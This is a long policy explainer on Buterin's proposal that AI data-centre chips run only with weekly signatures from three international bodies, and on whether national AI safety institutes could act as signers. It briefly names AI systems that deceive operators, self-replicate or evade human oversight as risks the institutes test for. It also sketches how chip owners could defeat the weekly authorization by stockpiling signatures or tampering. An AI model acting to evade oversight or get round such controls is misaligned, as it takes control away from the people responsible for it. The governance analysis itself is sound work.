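# National AI safety institutes as signers for global AI compute

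## Weekly signatures for AI chips and what a signer must do

Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on large numbers of specialised chips, mostly in data centres. Writers on AI policy call these chips and the computing power they supply "compute". Chips are easier to count and control than software because they are expensive physical objects, and governments already restrict their export. In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested a much stronger control, under which industrial AI chips would keep running only if several international bodies signed a new authorization every week. If one of those bodies declined to sign, most of the world's AI computing would stop.

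Buterin did not name the bodies that would sign. National AI safety institutes are one set of candidates. Since 2023 the UK, the US, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and other governments have set up these public institutes to test and study advanced AI, and ten such bodies formed an international network in November 2024. Whether they could serve as signers depends on what the scheme requires a signer to do.

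### The proposal

Buterin (2025) set out the scheme in a few paragraphs of *d/acc*, a long essay on his own website. The title stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people while avoiding those that hand more power to a central authority. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available compute by roughly 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to buy time to prepare. This pause is "soft" because it leaves some computing power running and doesn't affect consumer devices.

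Each industrial-scale AI machine would carry a trusted component that lets it keep working only if it receives "3/3 signatures once a week from major international bodies". At least one of the three bodies must have no military affiliation. To sign a message, a body uses a secret key, a long number that nobody else knows, to compute a code from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code came from the holder of the secret key, but cannot produce such a code. The chip would store the three public keys and check the three codes.

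In symbols, which Buterin does not use, let *m*ₜ be the message "week *t* is authorized" and σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ the signatures of the three bodies on it. The chip runs in week *t* if and only if

Verify(pk₁, *m*ₜ, σ₁) = Verify(pk₂, *m*ₜ, σ₂) = Verify(pk₃, *m*ₜ, σ₃) = true,

where pk₁, pk₂ and pk₃ are the public keys. The message contains the number of the week and nothing about the machine. Buterin calls such signatures device-independent, and most of the scheme's political character comes from this property. If each message carried a serial number, the signers could keep one laboratory's machines alive and switch off another's. With a single message for every chip, whoever authorizes one authorizes all of them.

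Three signers could privately give a valid authorization to one favoured army while telling everyone else that they had refused. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that chips could optionally also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain. Such a proof is a short piece of data that lets a checker verify that a statement is true without revealing anything further. The authorization would then work only once it was public, so anyone could copy it.

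The essay does not specify which bodies count as major, who would require chipmakers to install the component, how long a machine may run after missing a weekly signature, or whether a signer could withdraw a signature.

### Why he wanted it, and how much

Buterin was answering critics from the AI safety community. In a 2023 essay, he had argued for building defensive technology but offered little on slowing dangerous technology. The critics replied that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, another three years after that, which leaves no time to build defenses. Buterin found this the most compelling objection he had met, so he asked what regulation he would support in the least convenient case, where the risk is high and there are perhaps five years left.

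His first choice was legal liability. Users, developers, and companies that offer AI as a service would all pay for the damage their systems cause, and so perhaps would the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks for a catastrophic act. He liked liability because it does not depend on guesses about today's technology. California's bill SB-1047, the main American proposal of 2024, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and within months a strong Chinese model, DeepSeek v3, had appeared at a reported training cost of $6 million. The chip scheme was his second choice, which he would support if someone convinced him that liability was too weak.

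Vitalik Buterin was very concerned that liability is hard to apply to militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Courts cannot easily make an army pay damages, and he expects a government that writes a safety rule to exempt its own military and the companies close to it by default. Device-independent signatures make such an exemption harder, because it would require a different chip and not just a line in a statute. Buterin also contrasted the scheme with the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the US to win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin thought that was risky and preferred to limit everyone equally.

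He also argued that the capability burdens developers little until somebody uses it, that inspectors could verify it by random checks, and that the nuisance of fetching a signature every week would discourage anyone from extending the system to laptops. He added that compute has mattered to AI quality across several generations of the technology, so a tenfold or hundredfold cut could decide whether humans stop a runaway system. That last argument is in tension with his complaint about SB-1047. If training costs can fall as fast as the DeepSeek case suggests, the 1 to 10% of compute that survives a pause can do more every year. He concedes much of this. He expects a laptop to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today, and he calls both liability and the pause stopgaps.

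Since then Buterin has continued to support a pause but said little about the signatures. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, Buterin replied that policymakers and engineers should build a "pause button" able to remove 90 to 99% of computing power, rather than slow AI immediately. By November 2026 he was more favourable to a slowdown. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) quotes a post in which he says that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good", because better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two. The world can use that short delay to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological risks. This is an argument for building fewer chips now, whereas the 2025 scheme would let the build-out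 continue with a way to pause it.

Two other statements by Buterin are relevant to what signers would do. In July 2026, he said he was open to slowing or pausing AI but worried about plans that would leave control with a few governments or large companies, according to RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance de la IA* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet with its own interest in that worry, though the remark is consistent with his 2025 essay. He also wanted people to agree in advance on the indicators that would justify a slowdown. *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, from the Israeli news site Srugim, gives examples such as a pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people are losing control of the technology. Until one of them occurs, development would continue as usual. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put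 Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), a brief December item, reports that he objected to a plan in which safety-minded laboratories gain a lead and then press for a worldwide halt, because that would centralize the decisions.

None of these four accounts from 2026 mentions weekly signatures or reports that he has withdrawn the idea. They are second-hand summaries of posts, so the 2025 essay remains the only full statement of the scheme. Together, the essay and his later remarks put a condition on the choice of signers that "three major bodies" does not capture. Three agencies of three allied governments would satisfy the essay's wording if one of them had no military ties, but they would come close to the concentration of power he has been warning about since.

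### What the chips would have to do

Researchers call features of this sort hardware-enabled mechanisms. Modern data-centre processors already check their maker's signature on their firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, before they load it. Recent AI chips can also prove to an outside party which firmware they are running. Checking three more signatures once a week would take a negligible amount of work. The maker's signature only shows that the software is genuine, and the chip then runs for as long as its owner likes, whereas Buterin's scheme would require the weekly signatures for the chip to keep running. He described what industrial hardware "could be equipped" with, and no AI chip on general sale is known to stop working without permission from outside bodies.

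Timekeeping is harder than signing, because a chip must detect that a week has passed while its owner controls the power supply, the network and usually the clock. If the chip accepted any authorization with a higher week number than the last one it used, and counted a week of its own running time for each, an owner could leave machines in a warehouse for a year, save the 52 published authorizations, and use them one after another during a pause. Engineers normally solve this problem with a challenge, in which the device sends out a fresh random number and the other side signs it. But that signature works only for that device, so the signers would again have to authorize machines one by one. For one signature to work on every chip, each chip needs its own clock that the owner cannot reset, or a trustworthy way to get the date.

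The scheme also has to hold against owners who have the hardware for years and can open it, including government laboratories that can spend a great deal on a single chip. Defeating the component in one machine is much easier than defeating it in the tens of thousands that a large training run needs, and random inspections would have some chance of finding alterations on that scale. That chance depends on whether inspectors can get into the buildings, which the chip's design cannot guarantee.

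Finally, only new hardware would carry the component, and the chips already in data centres would keep running without it. If the world's total compute doubled each year, every new chip carried the component and nobody retired an old one, the uncontrolled share would fall to a half after one year and a quarter after two. It would reach 10%, the level needed to meet the 90% target, after about 3.3 years, and 1% after about 6.6. Faster growth or early retirement would shorten the wait, and firmware updates might cover some older machines, with weaker protection. On Buterin's five-year timetable, governments would have to decide to build the chips very early, long before any warning sign that might persuade them to do so.

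### An ordinary week and a week of refusal

Suppose that the chips exist, that there are three signers, and that authorizations expire at midnight on Sunday. During the week, each body's staff review the evidence they have agreed to consider, which includes test results on new models, incident reports and the state of any triggers. On Friday each body decides that nothing justifies a halt and signs the message for the coming week. They publish the three signatures, and data-centre operators everywhere download the same few hundred bytes and pass them to their machines. Anyone can carry the message, since nobody can alter it without invalidating the signatures. The chips check it and keep running on Monday as usual. This happens 52 times a year, and the scheme is tolerable only if nearly every renewal is this uneventful.

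In another week, C's staff conclude that a new system is slipping out of its developer's control. A and B disagree and sign. C refuses simply by not signing, so it doesn't have to send anyone an order or find the machines concerned. Every chip, including those running the system C fears, works normally until the old authorization expires at Sunday midnight. The scheme as Buterin words it can therefore lag behind the danger by up to a week, which is a long time in the "fast-paced battle" against a superintelligent AI that he has in mind. At midnight the controlled chips stop or run very slowly everywhere, including at the laboratory that caused the alarm and its competitors, in armies, in hospitals that rent AI services, and in countries that have no connection with A, B or C. Laptops and phones keep working, except for services that depend on a data centre.

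C can end the pause at any time by signing. But a soft pause of one or two years requires someone to refuse 52 to 104 weeks in a row, while companies and governments that are losing money and advantage try to change that signer's mind. If the pause has cut compute by 99%, one signed week at full power supplies as much computing as a hundred weeks of pause, so one lapse in two years would roughly double the total computing over that period.

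### Two ways for a signer to fail

A signer can wrongly sign or wrongly refuse. These errors have different causes, and remedies for one tend to make the other worse.

An institute may sign when it should refuse because its staff did not see the danger or developers did not show it to them. Staff who do see the danger may give in to pressure from a minister or a large employer. They may also sign out of habit. If a refusal is warranted once in ten years, the institute will have signed about 520 times by then and will be poorly placed to notice the exception. Someone who steals the secret key, or who can give orders to its holder, can also produce a signature that the institute would never have given.

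A signer may wrongly refuse to sign because of a false alarm. If it mistakes an ordinary week for a dangerous one even 1% of the time, it will halt the world's AI computing about five times in ten years. A signer may also withhold its signature to extract something unrelated, such as a trade concession. It may even fail to sign unintentionally, because a parliament has cut its budget, an attacker has shut down its network, or a new government has abolished it. The chips have no way to distinguish these cases from a considered judgement that AI has become too dangerous.

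If all three signers must sign, one wrongful refusal stops the chips, but a wrongful signature keeps them running only if the other two also sign. The rule therefore protects well against a captured or careless signer but poorly against an erratic or absent one. Other thresholds balance these risks differently, and the size of each risk depends on how independent the signers are.

Whether a wrong signature is worse than a wrong refusal depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. A wrong refusal does large, visible harm, but the signer can reverse it within hours. After a wrong signature, the signer can usually refuse the following week, unless irreversible harm has already occurred. Buterin wanted the pause button for that case. Someone who doubts it will arise has little reason to accept wrong refusals.

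### Five tests for a signer

Buterin says only that signers should be "major", "international" and free of military ties. The causes of failure above suggest five criteria, and a body that wants to hold a key would need to do reasonably well on all of them.

A signer needs staff with the technical judgement to tell a dangerous system from an impressive one, using evidence they can get each week, and accurately enough to keep false alarms rare. Triggers agreed in advance would make this easier, though of the examples that Srugim lists, only signs of lost control call for expertise in AI. AI testers have no special competence to judge whether automation has caused a jump in unemployment.

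A signer needs more than a formal right to refuse. Its director must be able to say no to the government that pays the salaries and to the companies whose cooperation the tests depend on, and to keep saying no for a year or more. Buterin's requirement that one body have no military ties is a crude version of this test, because it rules out a defence ministry but allows a civilian agency that takes orders from the same cabinet.

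A signer needs a firm basis in law, because without one it may be free to refuse in practice one week and lose that freedom the next. The law must give it the power to hold the key and decide whether to sign, and must say whether a minister or a court can order it to sign. The institutes differ in legal form, and few governments had anything like this power in mind when they founded them. Some law must also oblige chipmakers and chip owners to use the controlled hardware.

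Countries affected by a refusal would need a reason to accept it. Because the signature is device-independent, each decision applies to every country at once, including those that had no part in it. A government with no signer it trusts has a motive to buy or build chips without the component. If more than a tenth of the world's compute lies outside the scheme, even a unanimous refusal misses Buterin's target for the soft pause. Including signers that many governments trust is therefore partly a matter of fairness and partly a matter of whether the pause would work.

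The last test for a signer is continuity. Chips stay in service for years with the public keys inside them, so the body that holds the matching secret key has to outlast elections, reorganisations and shifts in AI policy, or pass the key to a successor that the other signers and the affected countries accept. Unless it decides to refuse, it must sign on time every week, even during holidays, strikes and cyberattacks. If it does refuse, it must withstand the consequences for as long as the pause lasts.

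## The government AI institutes and their network

The institutes test AI systems and advise governments, but none has authority over chips, and only one can order a company to do anything. The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US, and the European Commission, which acts for the EU. Each body's legal form matters for a weekly signature because the official who guards a secret key may not have the legal right to use it.

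Most of the dates and hosts in the table come from the Japan AI Safety Institute's (2025) overview of its foreign counterparts.

| Member | Body and start | Host | Legal basis | Mandate | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute, November 2023 | Science ministry (DSIT) | Prime minister's announcement | Study and test advanced AI, inform governments | No |
| US | CAISSI, February 2024 | NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department | Directives of the Commerce Secretary | Test AI for national-security risks, serve as industry's contact point | No |
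| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | IPA, an agency under the economy ministry | Joint decision of ministries | Study evaluation methods, write guidance | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | ETRI, a state-funded laboratory | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | Identify and evaluate serious AI risks | No, but the government can inspect and fine |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, probably 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Build testing tools, research evaluation | No |
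| Canada | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Innovation ministry | Government decision | Research AI risks and evaluation | No |
| France | INESIA, February 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Government decision | Coordinate existing state laboratories | No |
| Australia | Institute announced November 2025 | Industry department | Government decision | Test AI, advise regulators | No |
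| Kenya | No institute listed | Government representation | None specific to AI testing | Take part in the Network | No |
| European Commission | AI Office, May 2024 | The Commission itself | Commission decision and the EU's AI Act | Apply the Act to general-purpose models, promote AI use | Yes |

### The British directorate and the American centre

The British institute is the oldest. The prime minister announced it on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then science minister to a House of Lords committee. It took over the staff of a temporary government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Parliament passed no law to create it. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, describes itself as a directorate (an administrative division) of the science ministry. A directorate has no legal existence apart from its ministry, so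 any key the institute held would legally belong to the minister. A later minister could also close the institute without asking Parliament.

The UK government gave its AI Safety Institute a narrow role from the start. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The paper defines an evaluation as a study of a system's capabilities and safeguards, and expressly denies that it is a pass-or-fail test. A weekly authorization is a pass-or-fail decision, so giving UK AISI a key would reverse this part of its design. The government's caution was partly technical, because it thought evaluations might miss the limits of a system's abilities and could not guarantee that safeguards work.

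The same paper contains the best support for a larger role. One of its four priorities for testing is loss of control, which covers systems that deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to stop them. Ministers hoped the tests would give early warning and lay a technical foundation for international governance. So the subject that worries Buterin was within the institute's remit from its first day. But the institute had no right to the evidence, and relied on a pledge by leading AI companies to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems and on information that companies chose to share.

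The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a new role and name for it, and in 2026 its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It follows the directives of the Commerce Secretary. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment testing. These built on earlier partnerships that the centre had renegotiated to fit the Secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. A change in US policy can therefore alter the terms of the centre's access to models.

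The current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes the centre industry's main point of contact with the government. Its staff sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks". The examples given are cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. The centre also assesses adversaries' AI systems and must protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If a British or Korean signer refused to sign, American chips in American data centres would stop. The centre would then belong to a scheme that does what its mandate tells it to prevent, so Washington would have to rewrite the mandate before the centre could join in good faith.

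### Japan's secretariat and South Korea's statute

Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the announcement by the economy ministry, METI, lists its provisional tasks as examining criteria and methods for safety evaluation and working with the American and British institutes. Ten ministries and agencies set it up with five research and technology organisations, and by August 2025 the number of ministries and agencies had grown to twelve. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute. Below it, a steering committee chaired by the institute's director assesses the projects, and a secretariat at IPA does the work.

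The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) calls the institute a "virtual organization" because it joins bodies that keep their own rules for handling information, and says that its many layers make it hard to act quickly. The Cabinet Office and the ministries issue directives, and the institute investigates and proposes methods. Under this arrangement the government would probably treat a refusal to sign as a policy decision, so up to twelve ministries might want a say in it before Sunday midnight. Many staff are on loan from ministries and private companies. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, was also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings when the institute published its overview in August 2025.

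Japan's 2025 AI law did little for the institute's legal standing. The four chapters in the Cabinet Office's text of the bill cover general provisions, basic measures, a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters, and none is about the institute. In July 2026 the cabinet revised its AI guidelines and called for a much stronger institute, as Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* reported. It chose to do this through cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, which would add to the institute's skill but leave its legal position unchanged.

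South Korea has gone furthest in writing its AI safety institute into national law. The institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) and was still there in February 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보*. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the OECD's summary, the Act gives the institute a legal basis as a specialised body that protects people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks.

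Commentators differ on whether the Act created the institute. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the Act as establishing it. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the institute already existed, and that the Act called on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" one. If that wording is right, the law protects the institute's function more firmly than the institute itself. The minister could designate a different body, so a signature scheme would need a rule for transferring the key. Parliament can also change the terms, and it amended the Act twice before the law took effect.

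The *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, would apply the Act's safety duties to developers of any system whose training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a company can be fined if it defies a corrective order or refuses an inspection, though the ministry has promised a year's grace before it imposes any fines. The government holds these powers. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation (2026), Articles 40 and 43 cover investigations and fines, while Article 12 covers the institute. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, recommended amending Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems already in use, which suggests that the article did not clearly authorize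 this.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's agenda overlaps with Buterin's concerns. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists examples of risks to be managed nationally, such as models that could help make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight or replicate without consent. But the Act excludes AI used solely for national defence or security, so the institute with the strongest statutory footing works under the kind of military exemption that Buterin wanted to prevent.

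### A university centre, a coordinating body and the remaining members

Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which provides tools for testing language models. The Japanese overview dates this designation to May 2025, probably a slip for 2024, because Singapore was already a founding member of the Network in November 2024. Of all the arrangements, a university centre is the furthest from a minister's daily instructions, which may make its signature more credible abroad. It also has the least public authority, and the government can presumably withdraw its designation as the national institute. A university would also want to know who pays if companies sue it for refusing to sign.

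France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in February 2025 to coordinate existing laboratories and agencies without forming a new legal entity. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security helps steer it. Canada opened an institute under its innovation ministry in November 2024. Australia had belonged to the Network for a year when its government announced an institute in November 2025. The Japanese overview lists Kenya as a member of the Network but lists no institute or equivalent body there.

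Buterin requires at least one of the three signers to have no military affiliation, and many of these bodies would have trouble filling that role. The American centre works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, Japan's Ministry of Defense sits on the council above the Japanese institute, and under its founding paper, the UK institute was to draw on defence and security specialists. All three institutes would qualify if "affiliation" meant only command by a military body, but if it included regular joint work, the choice would narrow, perhaps to the university centre in Singapore and a few civilian ministries.

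### The one member with power over companies

The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is the exception in the table's last column. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require providers of general-purpose AI models to hand over documents and give access for evaluation. It can ask them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and since August 2026 it can fine them. The Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of Korea's, so it covers more models.

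These powers are valuable to a signer because they let it demand evidence. An institute that can compel nobody could still stop the chips by refusing to sign, but it would decide each week on evidence that the companies chose to provide, and those companies would lose the most from a refusal. The AI Office could demand the documents, but it enforces the Commission's law in the Commission's name, so the decision would rest with the commissioners, who also answer for Europe's economy and trade.

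### How the Network works

The Network grew out of the AI safety summits that began in the UK in 2023. On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which created no legal duty. On 21 November 2024, the ten bodies launched the Network in San Francisco and adopted a mission statement.

The founders called the Network a forum for technical expertise and described themselves as technical organisations. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) names four areas of work: research on risks, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members "plan" work in every area and qualify each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They agreed to work within their existing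 mandates, so membership gives an institute no powers beyond those its own government has granted. The statement has no voting rule, budget, procedure for joining or leaving, or way to settle disputes.

The working arrangements have been equally light. In San Francisco the members discussed synthetic content, joint testing of models and risk assessment of advanced systems, and Japan and Singapore led a session on testing in several languages. By August 2025 the US chaired the Network and the UK ran its secretariat. Members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and took the present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this role as helping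 to shape work on measurement. The role carries no authority to instruct the other members. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul alongside another machine-learning conference, ICML.

The Network publishes no record of votes and announces results as the common position of its members, so the members appear to decide by consensus. Consensus suits a forum that produces advice but would be a poor way to make a weekly decision. A signature threshold would solve part of this problem, because each institute would sign or decline separately, without a meeting. The members would still have to decide beforehand on the content of the message, when it expires and whose signatures count.

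The meeting in Seoul coincided with the Network's first best-practice document. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, keep logs and find errors. It also covers capability elicitation, which means drawing out the best a model can do, since a poorly prompted model may look less dangerous than it is. Next, the members plan to write guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

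Shared methods would help a group of signers. If three institutes measure the same model in three ways, one may refuse to sign because of a result that another would dismiss as an artefact of the test, and the public could not tell which was right. Some of the advice that members published alongside the document is also relevant to signers. The French institute recommended that evaluators with limited resources first identify the decision that a test will inform and the results that would change it. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. Signers would have to decide what to withhold after every refusal, since affected countries would demand the evidence and some of it would be unsafe to publish.

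Nothing the Network has done binds its members. The Seoul statement and the mission statement record intentions, the December 2025 changes concern a name and a coordinating role, and the July 2026 document is guidance that evaluators may ignore. A member could stop attending without breaking any law or agreement. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act do bind companies, but European and Korean legislators enacted them, and the Network has no part in enforcing them.

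### What an authorization would require

A signed weekly message from one of these institutes would have no effect today, because no chip checks for it. The countries where companies design and make advanced chips would therefore first have to pass laws requiring a component that checks the signatures. An American law would matter most, because American companies design most of these chips.

Each signer would then need its own law. That law would have to settle who holds the key and who can give orders about it, state the grounds for a refusal, and protect the institute's staff from lawsuits over the resulting losses. Britain would probably need an act of Parliament to turn a directorate into a separate legal body, while Korea could start by amending Article 12. Japan's legislature would have to take the decision out of a structure that runs through a dozen ministries.

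Countries would have to agree by treaty on the signers, the threshold, the text of the weekly message, and the warning signs that justify a refusal. The treaty would also have to specify who inherits a key when a government abolishes or merges an institute, and commit the parties not to make, sell or buy industrial AI chips without the component. That commitment would be the hardest to obtain, because governments outside the Network would have reason to withhold it.

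Instead of relying on a treaty, the US Congress could pass a law that requires the component in every chip American companies sell and names three signers. Other countries would get the scheme with the chips they bought. This would be much faster than a treaty, but a later Congress could repeal the requirement or name new signers for the next generation of chips. Other governments would also see the scheme as an American control that foreign institutes merely helped to operate, and some of them would build or buy alternatives.

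The scheme would also need a small permanent office to publish the exact message for the coming week, keep the register of public keys, confirm that the signatures have arrived and pass evidence between signers who may not trust each other with it. The British ministry that now coordinates the Network could do the clerical work. But if the Network signed as a single body with one key, it would need legal personality, a voting rule and staff who answer to all ten members. Otherwise the government that coordinates the Network would in practice control its key.

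## Three views on giving the institutes a signature

No published proposal appears to give the institutes a key to the world's AI chips. Several writers have argued about what the institutes should become and who should be able to halt AI development, and their premises can support three views. The first is that the institutes should sign. The second is that they should measure and leave the decision to someone else. The third is that government offices are the wrong bodies to restrain governments. Each view has defenders in print, but they were writing about treaties, testing or militaries, and applying their arguments to weekly signatures is an inference they haven't made.

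### The institutes should sign

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with human extinction, comes closest to this view. In an essay for TIME in late 2024, he proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whose members, including at least the US and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The halt would not apply to existing systems or narrow tools. Barten would have the safety institutes decide what "too close" means. He argued that they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private companies that build those models. He conceded that the question will remain hard, "but someone will need to answer it".

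Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned the idea into treaty provisions. The institutes would set and revise a threshold of training compute. Public testers with access to a model's inner workings would repeatedly examine any model above the threshold during its development. Development would have to pause unless the institutes were convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk. They could demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risk stays below a stated level. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, which would close the exemption that worries Buterin.

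This is close to a renewable permission, but it differs from a signature. The institutes would judge one model at a time, whereas a missing signature stops nearly every industrial chip. They also couldn't stop anything themselves. The paper's abstract describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development", but its recommendations leave enforcement to the states that join the treaty. A government that disliked its institute's finding could ask for a second opinion and let the training run finish in the meantime. Under Buterin's scheme, the institute would only have to withhold its signature to stop the run. Someone who accepts Barten's reasons for trusting the institutes' judgment could therefore ask why governments should be free to ignore it.

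Other writers who would build on the institutes give them much smaller roles than holding a signing key. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the Network arguably the main concrete effort at international coordination on AI safety, and *Safer together*, on the OECD's AI policy site, counts it among the most promising initiatives. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, proposes in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* a secretariat in which the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would hold permanent seats while other members rotated. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that the institutes help write technical standards. The Atlantic Council wants them to be "trusted nodes within an international network", part of a public infrastructure that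 need not be centrally controlled.

The best practical argument for giving the institutes a signature is that it would save time. Buterin was planning for a world with perhaps five years left. The usual model for a new world body is the International Atomic Energy Agency. A UN conference approved its statute in 1956, and its mandate grew twelve years later under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The institutes already have staff, hosts and some practice in working together. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. Public bodies also have an advantage over private evaluators in the most sensitive tests. Merlin Stein and colleagues, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review,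 would reserve tests of critical risks for public auditors with security clearances, because such tests may require access to a model's internals.

The political argument is that several institutes spread power more widely than one agency would. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a single international body to monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training. The campaign group PauseAI also wants an international AI safety agency, set up under a treaty. Whoever captured such an agency would control both the halt and the restart. With three institutes in three countries, anyone who wanted to keep the chips running despite a warning would have to win over three organisations under three governments. The 3-of-3 rule doesn't protect against a needless halt, because any one institute could cause it by withholding its signature.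 The institutes also belong to governments, most of which voters can remove. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that UK AISI is well placed to act as an "honest broker" because it is not a product of either AI superpower, although they have research in mind.

UK AISI itself denies that its evaluations can certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues note. In his TIME essay, Barten would let developers continue with more general AI if they could show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, the level he says people accept for nuclear reactors. That is about one chance in 2.6 million for each of 52 weekly signatures, and no existing test of an AI model can measure a probability that small.

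A supporter can answer that a signature need only mean that no agreed warning sign had appeared that week. This makes signing easier to justify, but not refusing to sign. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues also discuss, points out that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that does well is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions about biology and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. So an institute would often have decent grounds to sign, but would seldom have evidence strong enough to justify stopping most of the world's AI computing. Righetti proposes designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers and the public beyond doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make bioweapons with a model's help.

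### The institutes should measure and someone else should decide

The institutes' description of themselves supports a narrower role. The 2024 mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes says that members help governments and society understand risks and "suggest solutions", which leaves the choice among solutions to others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly grouped safety research and consensus on risks under science and technology, and monitoring compliance and controlling inputs under rulemaking and enforcement, with different model institutions for each group. It also noted that governments could divide the work in other ways.

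One reason for the division is access. UK AISI's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that a request from the White House was enough to interrupt it in 2026. A company that lends a model to the institute now gets expert testing and some credit for caution. If the institute held a key, the company would be supplying evidence that could shut down its own data centres. It would have reason to send models late, restrict what testers could do with them, or turn to other evaluators. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit or end. But because one laboratory's dangerous model could stop its competitors' chips, each laboratory would also have a reason to want the others tested thoroughly.

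A law could compel access, as the EU's does. But such a law would make an institute a regulator, which the British government said its institute was not.

The other reason to keep measuring separate from signing is that combining them could distort the science. Staff who only measure can publish a tentative finding, correct it later, or disagree openly with a sister institute. If a result could lead to a missing signature, ministers and companies would have a stake in every choice of benchmark, prompt and cut-off score, and the staff would know it when they made those choices. A preliminary worry about one model might move markets before anyone had checked it. Climate policy is a precedent for keeping the jobs apart, since scientific panels assess the evidence and treaty parties decide what to do. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, call shared scientific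 understanding a precondition for progress on such problems.

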